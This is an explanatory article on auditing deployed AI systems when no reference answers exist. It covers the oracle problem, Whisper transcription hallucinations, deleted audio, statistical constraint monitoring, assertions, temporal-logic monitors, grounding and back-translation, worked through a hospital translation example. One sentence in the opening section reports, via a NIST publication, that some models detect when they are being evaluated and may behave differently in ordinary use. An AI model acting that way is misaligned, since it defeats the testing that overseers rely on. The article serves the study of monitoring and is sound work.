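# Runtime auditing of deployed AI systems: finding errors without reference answers and telling users

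## What a runtime audit is and why it lacks reference answers

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of its outputs, or of how an organisation runs it, against a stated standard. Auditors who check outputs usually want a reference, a trusted correct answer to compare with the system's output. Engineers also call this ground truth, or a label. For a program that reads X-rays, the reference might be a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy; for a translation program, it is typically a professional translation of the same text.

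A runtime audit is a systematic check of the outputs of a system in production, where people rely on them for real purposes. It can take place during use or afterwards, from the system's records. A development-stage audit takes place before release, usually on test cases whose correct answers the auditor already has. Few outputs in production come with a reference answer, because an organisation that already had the right answer to every input would have little need for the system.

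In an invented example used throughout, a hospital service machine-translates 10,000 discharge instructions a month from English for patients who do not read it. Each instruction is a sheet the patient takes home, listing the drugs, the doses, and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. Of the 10,000 translations, 200 (2%) contain an error that could harm a patient, such as a wrong dose or a missing "not". The hospital does not know this figure, and nothing marks which of the 10,000 fluent translations contain errors.

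### How the two kinds of audit differ

Before launch, the hospital could take 500 old instructions that professionals had already translated, run the machine on the English originals and compare the two translations. Once the service is running, no professional produces a second translation, so the hospital can no longer make this comparison.

| | Development-stage audit | Runtime audit |
|---|---|---|
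| Inputs | Test cases that the auditor selects, often from past records or public benchmarks | Whatever users submit, including new drug names, odd abbreviations and uses nobody planned for |
| References | Usually at hand for every test case | Missing for most outputs; some arrive late or cover only a sample |
| Time allowed | Days to months, within the release schedule | Seconds if the check must precede delivery, longer if the auditor works from records |
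| Access | The developer's teams see the model, code and training data; invited outsiders see part of this | The operator sees inputs and outputs, often without access to a vendor's model; a user sees single outputs |
| What the result decides | Release or no release | A warning to users, a correction or a repair |

Access varies a good deal within each column. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, distinguish white-box from black-box access. A company's own teams have white-box access, which lets them examine the system's internals. Outside researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Regulators and trusted third parties usually have a level of access between the two. Internal teams know the most about how the system works, but users encounter failures that never appeared in testing.

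A system that did well in testing before release still needs to be checked afterwards. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) divides the life of an AI service into new development, functional change, operation and disposal. Functional changes are frequent, and each one goes back through planning and testing as far as its size requires. Development-stage audits therefore recur, and runtime audits cover the periods between them. A system that keeps learning may also answer the same input differently after an update, so a result measured in March may not describe the system in June.

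Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input even without an update, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4. The NIST publication also mentions models that detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in ordinary use.

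### Why references are missing

Software testers faced this problem long before modern machine learning. They call a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct a test oracle, and the oracle problem is the lack of one that is both reliable and practical. A sorting routine is easy to test because the tester only has to check that the items are in order and none are missing. A program that simulates next century's climate has no such oracle, so testers use partial oracles instead. For example, on a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. A route planner that gives two different lengths has a fault, but the tester learns little if the lengths agree, since both may be wrong in the same way.

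The NIST publication records how practitioners describe the problem in deployed AI. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Meanwhile, its staff reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers by the same themes.

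Rao and colleagues drew six categories of monitoring and a long list of obstacles from this material. One category, functionality monitoring, concerns whether a system continues to work as intended. They name the lack of high-quality ground truth as a barrier to it, and attendees complained of this directly. Rao and colleagues also quote a paper on digital health, according to which labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A collection of expert opinion like this is good evidence that practitioners run into the barrier, but it doesn't show how many deployed systems are affected.

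*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. So labels may be scarce partly because nobody arranged to collect them.

Delay is the simplest reason reference answers are missing. A bank that grants a five-year loan may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. In the hospital, a patient whose translated sheet doubles the dose of a blood thinner may bleed three weeks later and go to a different emergency department, where nobody asks to see the sheet. By then the service has sent out about 7,000 more translations. Even when the outcome is known, it is only a rough reference, because some patients recover despite a wrong instruction and others get worse after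 following a correct one. Statisticians can work with late labels, but the labels still arrive after the patient has gone home.

An expert could supply a reference right away, but expert time is expensive. Suppose a bilingual nurse needs 15 minutes to check one translated instruction. Checking all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time staff, and finding each harmful error would take 12.5 hours of reading. A hospital with that many bilingual nurses could have them do the translation instead. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau report that their clinical-notes software company, Nabla, spent three years and $5 million on an effort that included annotating 7,000 hours of medical conversations by hand. The money seems to have paid for more than the labels, since the company also trained its own model on them. Most operators therefore check a sample and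 estimate the rest.

Some tasks have many right answers, and even an unlimited budget would not reduce them to one. For example, one Spanish translator might render "Do not stop taking the tablets without asking your doctor" as "No deje de tomar las pastillas sin consultar a su médico", and another as "Antes de suspender el tratamiento, hable con su médico" (before suspending the treatment, talk to your doctor). Both are safe for the patient, though they share few words. Deleting "No" from the first version changes only one word, but the sentence then tells the patient to stop the tablets without asking. If the first version were the reference, a crude score that counts shared words would rank this dangerous sentence far above the harmless paraphrase. A reference for open-ended text is one acceptable answer among many, so the auditor still has to decide which departures from it count as errors.

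Some outcomes are also visible only for the cases on which somebody acted. Suppose a bank's model approves 7,000 of 10,000 loan applications and refuses 3,000. After some years the bank can count how many of the 7,000 loans defaulted, and so how many it should have refused. But it cannot tell whether 600 or 2,400 of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A lender can address this by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but few hospitals could run such an experiment on patients.

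Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. If doctors treat a patient early because of an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the sepsis never develops, the alarm will look false in the records.

User complaints have the same defect. Attendees at the NIST workshops expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy users would answer them. The problem is worse for the translation service, where the patients most exposed to errors are the least able to report them. They cannot read the English original, so they have no way of knowing when the translation departs from it.

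### When someone has deleted the evidence

Some systems erase the material that could have served as a reference. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported for the Associated Press that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that Nabla built on Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. The tool transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Nabla estimated that it had been used in 7 million medical visits. The company's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the reporters that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without the ground truth.

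The audio is the input, and a reference is the transcript a careful listener would write from it. Losing the audio is worse than lacking a reference, because it also rules out every check that compares an output with its source.

The erasure mattered because Whisper was known to add text that nobody had spoken. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University, Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia and their colleagues ran more than 13,000 short clips through it. Burke and Schellmann report that the researchers found 187 such additions, a little over 1%, and judged nearly 40% of them harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper added a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection for studying aphasia, a language disorder.

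The researchers could count errors because an archive had kept the recordings. Their error rate does not apply to the 7 million visits, because the clips were much shorter than a consultation and Nabla had adapted the model to medical speech. Nobody can count the errors in those visits because the audio no longer exists, so the number remains a guess.

Nabla (2024) responded within days by running the 187 clips through its own engine, and declared its model immune to the problem. This is the company's own claim, and it could run the test only because someone else had archived the clips. Whisper had failed on all of these clips, so the test can show whether Nabla's model shares Whisper's failures, but it is a poor way to find failures specific to Nabla's model.

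Practice has changed little since. In late 2026, Nabla still did not store audio by default, and it kept clinical notes for 14 days unless a client chose another period. In her NPR column *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, the physician Mara Gordon, who uses such a tool, writes that most of these systems delete the recording and the note after a set time (Gordon, 2026). Nurses who use Microsoft's Dragon Copilot can read the transcript but cannot play back the recording. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says in one answer that audio is not retained after processing, and in another that Microsoft keeps audio, transcripts and drafts for up to 90 days to support the service. Either way, the person who signs the note cannot check it against the recording. Outside medicine, ChatGPT's record mode also deletes audio immediately after transcription, according to OpenAI's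 *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*.

Privacy is a serious reason for all this deletion, and Rao and colleagues list the risk of infringing it among the barriers common to every kind of monitoring. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance for the English health service last edited in June 2026, allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital could use that exception to keep a small random share of recordings for a limited time. But clinicians who use NHS England's sample wording promise patients that the recording will be deleted once they have checked the notes, so a hospital that kept some recordings would have to tell patients something different.

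The easiest check on Whisper also requires the audio. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error, so no one has to write a reference transcript. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that a later version, Whisper large-v3, still produced text for 40.3% of such inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). An auditor with the recordings could check whether the transcript of a consultation contains words where the audio is silent.

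Companies that lack reference answers monitor indirect signals of errors instead. Abridge, another maker of note-taking software, told reporters that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after deployment, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Edits reveal only the errors that a clinician noticed and fixed. If the number of edits falls, the notes may have improved, or clinicians may be reading them less carefully. Counting errors directly takes far more work. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in notes from three deployed products, used a verification panel and three sessions of blind judging by clinicians to arrive at 618 findings, some of which describe the same error twice.

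### Auditing as the statistical monitoring of constraints

An auditor who cannot be certain about each output can still estimate how likely the system as a whole is to break a rule. Vadlamani and colleagues build their position paper on this idea, arguing that auditors should treat the job as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a measurable property that the system must maintain, such as a limit on harmful errors or on the difference in error rates between two groups of people. The auditor uses incomplete and noisy observations to estimate how far the system is from the limit, and attaches a margin of uncertainty. The auditor repeats the estimate as the system and its users change, and calls for intervention when the risk of a violation passes an agreed threshold.

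For the translation service, let *R* be the probability that an instruction contains a harmful error, and let the hospital set the constraint *R* ≤ 1%. The true value is 2%, so the service violates the constraint. Suppose a bilingual nurse checks 100 random translations and finds two harmful errors. This matches the true rate, but a service with *R* = 1%, which meets the constraint, would also show two or more errors in about one in four such samples. An honest auditor would report that the service may well violate the constraint and that the hospital needs more evidence, since reporting only "2%" would hide this uncertainty.

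The paper gives two reasons for preferring such a scheme to a fixed test. Data and users change after release, so the system has to be evaluated again. Operators must also correct a live system quickly, often without time to retrain the whole model, so the auditor's results should feed directly into smaller updates.

The result of an audit can depend heavily on who writes the constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared how often the tool had rated Black and white defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, and concluded that it was biased. The developer defended the tool using the same data but a different measure, the share of people rated high risk who did not reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot settle an audit whose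 criterion is in dispute, and they concede that AI safety is defined far less precisely than fairness.

A harder objection is that statistical methods still need some reference labels, even if only a few or poor ones, or an assumption that replaces them. One proposed pipeline relies on a held-out auditing set that is exchangeable (statistically interchangeable) with earlier calibration data. A hospital that has just opened a new department would first have to show that this still holds. The proposal also assesses the system as a whole, so knowing that *R* exceeds 1% does not identify which patient has the wrong sheet.

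### Audit or monitoring

Many people would call all of this monitoring and keep the word audit for an independent examination, as in accounting. NIST also calls it monitoring, and defines the term broadly enough to include any type of measurement of a system in operation. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), audits in aerospace require independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests at the level where the fault would occur. Practices called AI audits often lack this independence. Of the 58 documents on system-level AI audits that the paper analysed, nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

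The choice of word affects how much an outsider should trust the result. Ema and colleagues hold that even internal auditors must have no conflict of interest with the department they examine. If the team that runs the translation service also checks it and reports few errors, a regulator has reason to ask who chose the sample and who stood to lose from a bad result. One attendee at the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring, given the number of compliance failures.

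An outside auditor who visits once a year cannot stop a wrong dose from going home with a patient this afternoon, so the operator almost has to be the one who checks the system during use. Here, "runtime audit" means that systematic check, whoever performs it. A particular audit may or may not be independent.

An auditor has two questions to answer. The first is whether a particular output is wrong, which matters to the patient at the discharge desk. Answering it requires a detector, which is any rule, score or model that marks an output as probably wrong without a reference answer. The mark on a single output is called a flag. The second question is whether the system has become worse, perhaps through drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct outputs. An auditor can answer one question without being able to answer the other. A hospital might establish that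 harmful errors had doubled from 200 to 400 a month without being able to identify any of the 400 patients, or it might catch a dangerous discharge sheet every day without knowing whether the service was getting better or worse.

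## Defining errors and checking outputs against rules and sources

Auditors need a written definition of an error before they can look for one. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, treat this as a precondition of any check. Such definitions are hard to agree on, even in fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers share a code of practice, but one widely used scale for grading claims has six points, another has five and ends in "uncheckable", and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

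The translation service could start its specification from a single sheet. Suppose the English reads: "Take 2.5 mg of warfarin (half a 5 mg tablet) once a day, in the evening. Do not take ibuprofen." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it makes bleeding more likely. The Spanish machine translation gives the dose as 25 mg. The hospital would add this to its list of errors to find, and grade each error by what a patient might do after reading the sheet.

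| Error | Example in the Spanish sheet | Grade | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered quantity | 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg | Critical | Holds the sheet |
| Reversed instruction | "Take ibuprofen" | Critical | Holds the sheet |
| Addition | A drug that the English does not mention | Critical | Holds the sheet |
| Omission | No line about ibuprofen | Critical for drugs, doses and warning signs, otherwise major | Holds the sheet if critical |
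| Wrong term | "Capsule" instead of "tablet" | Major | Has a nurse explain it at the desk |
| Clumsy language | Wrong gender agreement | Minor | Adds it to the monthly count |

The hospital also has to decide in advance how to grade doubtful cases, such as a sheet that leaves out "in the evening". Otherwise, two reviewers will grade the same sheet differently.

The reported error rate also depends on which grades are counted. Suppose that, besides the 200 sheets with a critical error, another 1,300 contain only major or minor ones. One manager could correctly report an error rate of 2% by counting only the sheets with critical errors, while another could correctly report 15% by counting every sheet with an error.

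### One record, two verdicts

ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS drew opposite conclusions from the same data because they made different choices of this kind. The example below uses invented round numbers to show how both could be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk rating, reoffended | 360 | 180 |
| High-risk rating, did not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
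| Developer's measure: share of high-risk ratings that were wrong | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| ProPublica's measure: share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 240 of 500 (48%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

By the developer's measure the tool treats the two groups alike. By ProPublica's, it is nearly three times as harsh on group A.

The gap follows from arithmetic. Treat a high-risk rating as a flag, so that precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend and sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends. The people whom the tool flags correctly then make up *p* × sensitivity of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − precision) / precision people with a wrong flag. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives:

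share of non-reoffenders flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

For group A this is 1 × 0.67 × 0.72, or 48%. For group B it is 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.60, or 17%. When *p* differs between the groups but precision is the same, the two results can match only if sensitivity differs, and then the tool misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group. So as long as the tool makes any wrong flags, it is unfair by at least one measure, and collecting more data won't change that.

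The hospital could have the same argument about its log. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 sheets are in Spanish, with 110 critical errors, and 1,000 are in Haitian Creole, with 90. If the limit is 3% for the service as a whole, the service passes at 2%. If the limit is 3% for each language, the Spanish sheets pass at 1.2% and the Haitian Creole sheets fail at 9%. The hospital should choose between these limits before it sees the counts, because afterwards people will know which limit gives the result they prefer.

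### What to log, and for how long

An auditor can apply a criterion only to what the log contains. For each sheet, the hospital needs to log the English input, because most of the checks below compare the output with it. If the system looked up a drug glossary, the log should hold the entries as they stood that day. Kekatos and colleagues complain that automated fact-checkers generally don't record which retrieved document settled a verdict, so a reader cannot tell whether a verdict was well supported or correct by chance. Recording the model version lets the auditor connect a burst of errors to an update. The log must also contain the output exactly as the patient received it, and the name of the recipient, because the hospital cannot warn anyone about a wrong sheet if it doesn't know who has it.

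Larger systems can fail in many more places, and logging everything takes a lot of resources. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the system's requirements to decide what to monitor. The developer lists every data path, meaning each input, intermediate result and output, identifies which requirement a fault on that path could break, and then monitors and logs only the paths that pose a real threat. In the paper's example, a system that helps to diagnose heart disease, the paths include heart traces, ultrasound images and the patient's history. The logs also let engineers study failures that the monitors missed. The proposal draws on methods that others had tested separately, and the paper reports no new experiment on the approach as a whole.

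Such a log is a second copy of thousands of people's medical details, with their names attached. A thief who breaks in takes about 30,000 sheets if the hospital keeps the log for 90 days, or 10,000 if it keeps it for 30. The hospital can reduce the damage by replacing each name with a code and letting a separate office hold the key. It could also keep the full text of a random sample of sheets and only the drug, dose and frequency from the rest, but then nobody could later discover a missing "not" in the sheets outside the sample. How long the hospital keeps the log should depend on how long a wrong sheet can do harm. For example, a patient with a three-month supply of warfarin may follow the same wrong instruction for three months.

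### Before delivery or afterwards

Checks can run before the patient gets the discharge sheet or later, from the log. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a monitor as a program that computes a verdict from the inputs and outputs so far, and a log auditor as one that computes the verdict for every step of a finished record. Any monitor can also be used to audit logs, by running the finished record through it one step at a time. A hospital can therefore apply the rule it uses at the discharge desk to last month's sheets.

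A check before delivery can prevent harm, but it has to be quick. Comparing two doses takes a fraction of a second, while a nurse's 15-minute review of every sheet would hold up the ward. When a check fails, the operator can withhold the output, ask the system for another one or switch to a safer model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) outlines three layers of protection for language models: a filter for forbidden words and patterns, rules from the field where the model is used, and a forecast of violations. It is a vision paper and does not measure how well the layers work together.

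After patients have received their sheets, there is time for slower checks, and the auditor can compare sheets with each other. If the same English sentence about warfarin appears in 400 sheets and the Spanish dose is 2.5 mg in 399 of them, the auditor can easily find the one that differs, but by then a patient has had it at home for some weeks.

### Result checking

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Blum and Kannan made this the basis of program checking in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). Blum and various co-authors had published on program checking since 1988. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) gives a formal definition, in which a checker receives an input *x* and can query the program without seeing its code. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs the correct answer with high probability. If the program is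 wrong on *x*, the checker outputs either "fail" or the correct answer, again with high probability. The checker checks one answer at a time, so a program with many faults can still pass on the inputs it handles correctly.

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers makes a good example. Suppose a program receives 1,071 and 462 and returns 21. To trust this without a checker, one would have to know that no larger number divides both. But the program can also return two further numbers, −3 and 7, as a certificate (extra output that makes the answer easy to verify). *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes what the checker does with them:

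1. It confirms that 21 divides both numbers: 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21.
2. It confirms that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = −3,213 + 3,234 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the sum in the second step, which is 21. So no common divisor can be larger than 21, which proves the answer. If the program had returned 7, it would have passed the first step, since 7 divides both numbers. But every sum of multiples of 1,071 and 462 is a multiple of 21, so none equals 7, and the checker would reject any certificate the program supplied.

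Running the program a second time would be a much worse check. It might expose a temporary hardware fault, but a mistake in the program would produce the same wrong answer twice.

A certificate also helps with less arithmetical tasks, such as sorting. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* explains that a checker can confirm in one pass that a list is in order, but confirming that it contains exactly the items of the original list is about as hard as sorting. If the program also reports each item's original position, the checker can confirm this in one more pass. The article compares this approach with proving once that a program is always correct, which for one 1,000-line compiler optimisation took a 10,000-line script and more than a year of an expert's work.

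Checking can be slow, though. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) points out that Blum and Kannan's checkers may rerun the program on modified inputs, as they do for the rank of a matrix (the number of its independent rows), and so may take longer than the original computation. Checkers can also be wrong. One researcher behind the 2013 framework used to argue that checkers are simple enough to be assumed correct. But when the team formalised a checker from LEDA, a library of algorithms, they found that it didn't test whether links supposedly selected from a network were in that network.

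There is no known certificate that a translation is good, so result checking applies only to fragments of a discharge sheet. One such fragment is the arithmetic in the warfarin line, where half of a 5 mg tablet is 2.5 mg. If a Spanish sheet prescribes "25 mg (half a 5 mg tablet)", a program that has read the numbers off the page can prove with very little computation that they are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. A sheet that prescribes 5 mg, as one 5 mg tablet, passes the check despite giving the wrong dose, because its numbers agree.

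### Assertions

When an answer has no certificate, an expert can often name something a correct output would never do. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to machine learning in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is a short function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, where 0 means the function flagged nothing. They wrote assertions for four tasks: analysing television news, detecting vehicles in street video, detecting vehicles from a car's own sensors, and classifying heart rhythms.

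The heart assertion came from European medical guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. So if a classifier switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, at least one of its outputs is wrong. The car assertion compared the vehicles detected by the camera with those detected by a laser scanner. If only one sensor detects a vehicle, one of the two is wrong, but the assertion doesn't identify which.

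For each of their six assertions, Kang and colleagues hand-checked 50 random cases in which it had fired. Counting only errors in the model's own output, precision ranged from 88% to 100%, with no false alarms from the heart assertion. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Some of the errors in the street video had higher confidence than about 94% of the detector's outputs, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence outputs would have missed them.

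Finding no false alarms in 50 cases is still compatible with a true false-alarm share of about 6% among the flags. The television footage consisted of segments already known to be problematic, which makes high precision easier to achieve. The researchers examined only cases in which an assertion had fired, so the figures don't measure sensitivity. An assertion that found only one error in a thousand could also have 100% precision. Kang and colleagues add that they had not thoroughly tested the method in systems that must react immediately, and that it cannot address faults such as bias in the training data.

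The models in that study are now outdated, but the method has spread because it depends so little on the model. Writing the rules takes the most work, and language models have begun to help with that. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used one to turn the existing tests of ordinary Java software into rules that run in production. It produced 334 checkers from 400 tests, and 300 of them passed validation on held-out tests. Each checker took about 15 seconds and $0.60 to produce, and the maximum slowdown from running one ranged from 2.7% to 40.3%, depending on the system. About one checker in ten was wrong even though each test spelled out the expected behaviour, so a pharmacist ought to read any generated rule before it can hold up patients' sheets.

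For the translation service, three assertions would guard against much of the danger from altered doses. Every number in the English must appear in the Spanish. Every drug named in either text must appear in the other. No daily dose may exceed the ceiling on the pharmacy's list, which the hospital might set at 15 mg for warfarin. Even the number check needs care, because many Spanish speakers write 2.5 as "2,5" and a naive comparison would flag thousands of correct sheets.

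If a number does not appear in the Spanish in any form, the translation contains an error, provided that the program has read both texts correctly and the specification forbids writing numbers as words. A dose above the ceiling is unusual but not necessarily an error, since a specialist may have intended it. None of the three assertions can catch a missing "not". An assertion can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a new sheet layout keeps the program from finding any numbers to compare.

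### Temporal rules

An auditor who looks at one output at a time can't check requirements about the order of events. Runtime verification deals with such requirements. Engineers write a rule in a formal language, and a monitor tests a running system's events against it.

Take the rule that whenever the service flags a sheet, the sheet must stay undelivered until a nurse has reviewed it. In linear temporal logic, a common language for such rules, it reads:

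□(flagged → (¬delivered U reviewed))

The box means "always", the arrow "implies", ¬ "not" and U "until". The monitor follows each sheet separately and, in the scheme of Alamdari and colleagues, returns one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither so far. If a patient receives a flagged sheet before the review, the verdict is permanently "violated". Otherwise it remains "neither so far", because the rule also covers all future events. This is true even if a flagged sheet is never reviewed, because the formula sets no time limit for the review and a finite log can't rule out a later one. The hospital therefore also needs a deadline, say 30 minutes.

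Kekatos and colleagues point out which properties such logics cannot express. A formula can require an alarm to fire within a given number of steps after drift begins, but the basic logic cannot limit the false-alarm rate over a rolling window, because its formulas combine true and false statements and cannot count or divide. One could in principle write out every forbidden combination, but for the rule "no more than 5 false alarms among the last 100 flags", a formula that lists every possible set of six false alarms would need about 1.2 billion entries. Engineers would rather use a richer logic with counting, or a language that computes on streams of numbers. With either one, the hospital would still need someone to check the sheets to find out which flags were false.

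Alamdari and colleagues proved that their monitor never returns a wrong "violated" or "satisfied" if a perfect labeller identifies which events have occurred. This assumption is nearly realistic for computer records, where a delivery either has an entry or doesn't, but it is a strong one for free text. Their method uses a language model to label events (such as "the agent greeted the customer") and logic to reason about their order.

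They compared this division of labour with language models that judged a whole log against rules in plain English, using simulated tasks such as delivering packages by truck and cooking a meal. Small models that only labelled events matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. The judges' accuracy fell as the events got further apart and the number of rules grew. The correct answers in this test came from the same logical monitor with perfect labels, so a judge that read an English rule differently from its formal translation lost points even when its reading was reasonable. But the decline with distance is hard to explain by wording alone, and it is a good reason not to rely on a language model to check the order of events that are far apart in a log.

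For the warfarin sheet, the temporal rule proves that staff broke the procedure. It does not check the dose itself, and a nurse can satisfy it by clicking "reviewed" without reading. The monitor takes little compute, but every event it refers to must be logged reliably.

### Metamorphic relations

An auditor who doesn't know the correct output may still know how it should change when the input changes. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation. One example is the route planner's equal lengths in both directions. In translation, replacing one patient's name with another should change only the name, and adding "not" to an instruction should reverse its meaning in Spanish.

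If the relation must hold and the two outputs break it, at least one of them is wrong. The method fails when the same mistake affects both outputs in the same way. In the warfarin sheet, for example, suppose the machine loses decimal points, so 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg. The auditor triples the English dose to 7.5 mg and expects the Spanish dose to triple too. It rises from 25 mg to 75 mg, so the relation holds even though both Spanish doses are dangerously high. If the auditor had instead changed the English dose to 3 mg, which has no decimal point to lose, the Spanish dose would have fallen from 25 mg to 3 mg when it should have risen slightly. The auditor therefore needs some idea of how the system might fail when choosing what to change.

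Each relation requires at least one additional run of the system, so three relations per sheet would mean 30,000 more translations a month. Comparing exact wording would also cause false alarms, because changing "one tablet" to "two tablets" rightly changes the Spanish noun and perhaps the verb, and a language model may produce different wording when run again on the same input. The comparison should therefore cover doses, drugs and negations instead. A program can compare doses with the English directly, so metamorphic relations are more useful for properties that can't be checked that way, such as whether the system's advice changes with the patient's name.

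### Grounding

Many AI systems are given a source to work from, such as a document to summarise, a set of search results or, for the hospital, the English sheet. Grounding means checking that the output follows from this source. The auditor, or more often a program, splits the output into separate claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "warfarin". The auditor or program then finds the relevant passage for each claim and decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

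The Spanish sheet yields at least these claims: the drug is warfarin, the dose is 25 mg, the patient takes half of a 5 mg tablet, once a day, in the evening, and does not take ibuprofen. The English contradicts the 25 mg dose and supports the rest. If the machine had left out the line about ibuprofen, every remaining claim might still be correct, so this procedure would find no error. To catch omissions, the hospital also has to split the English into claims and look for each one in the Spanish.

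Splitting a statement into separate claims can cause errors, such as turning "take paracetamol only if you have pain" into "take paracetamol". Kekatos and colleagues report mixed results for splitting, because it improves accuracy but also adds noise. In the works they reviewed, they found no criterion that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the whole. They also cite an objection to the entire approach, which is that a statement can follow from its source and still mislead because readers infer more than it asserts. For example, a sheet that correctly lists two minor side effects but omits the serious one might reassure a patient who ought to come back.

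When the claims are about numbers, the final comparison can be exact. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a system that looks up the figures behind a financial claim in company filings, translates the claim into a formula and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. In a test with 600 incorrect claims, VeriFin accepted none, while the comparison systems accepted 6 to 92 (1% to 15%). This suggests that VeriFin would accept fewer than about 0.5% of incorrect claims like those in the test. However, a program that rejected every claim would also accept no incorrect ones, so evaluating VeriFin also requires knowing what share of correct claims it accepts.

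The solver's guarantee also covers only the formula. If the translation into a formula is wrong, the system issues what Kekatos and colleagues call a "confidently wrong certificate", which is more dangerous than a guess without a certificate because people have reason to trust it. For example, if the translation turned "half a tablet" into "a tablet", the solver would prove something about the wrong dose.

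For ordinary prose, another language model usually decides whether a passage supports a claim, and it makes errors of its own, as do models that score quality by general judgement. Grounding therefore gives evidence of an error, and gives proof only where the program compares names and quantities mechanically. The number of comparisons grows with the length of the text. A full discharge sheet with 40 claims, checked in both directions, needs 80 comparisons, or 800,000 a month for the service.

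Grounding also doesn't test whether the source is correct. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was responsible for false statements by its chatbot. If such a chatbot works from the airline's written policy, a grounding check can catch a statement that departs from the policy, but it will pass an outdated answer if the policy document is out of date.

### Back-translation

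Checking a translation against its source requires a person or a model that understands both languages. With back-translation, the person doesn't need to know both. To check a Spanish translation of an English text, a machine translates the Spanish back into English, and someone who reads only English compares the result with the original.

If the Spanish sheet says "Tome ibuprofeno" where it should say "No tome ibuprofeno", the translation back into English will read "Take ibuprofen", and any doctor will see the error. A wrong dose in the Spanish is just as easy to see, because machine translation back into English normally leaves a figure such as "25 mg" unchanged.

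Back-translation can hide other errors. The Spanish word "once" means eleven. Suppose the first machine leaves the English word "once" untranslated and produces "Tome 2,5 mg de warfarina once al día". A Spanish-speaking patient may read this as an instruction to take the drug eleven times a day. The second machine, trained on text that mixes the two languages, may treat "once" as a stray English word and return "Take 2.5 mg of warfarin once a day", so the English-speaking doctor sees a perfect match. More generally, a machine that is good at inferring the intended meaning will repair a bad sentence and so hide the defect that would confuse the patient.

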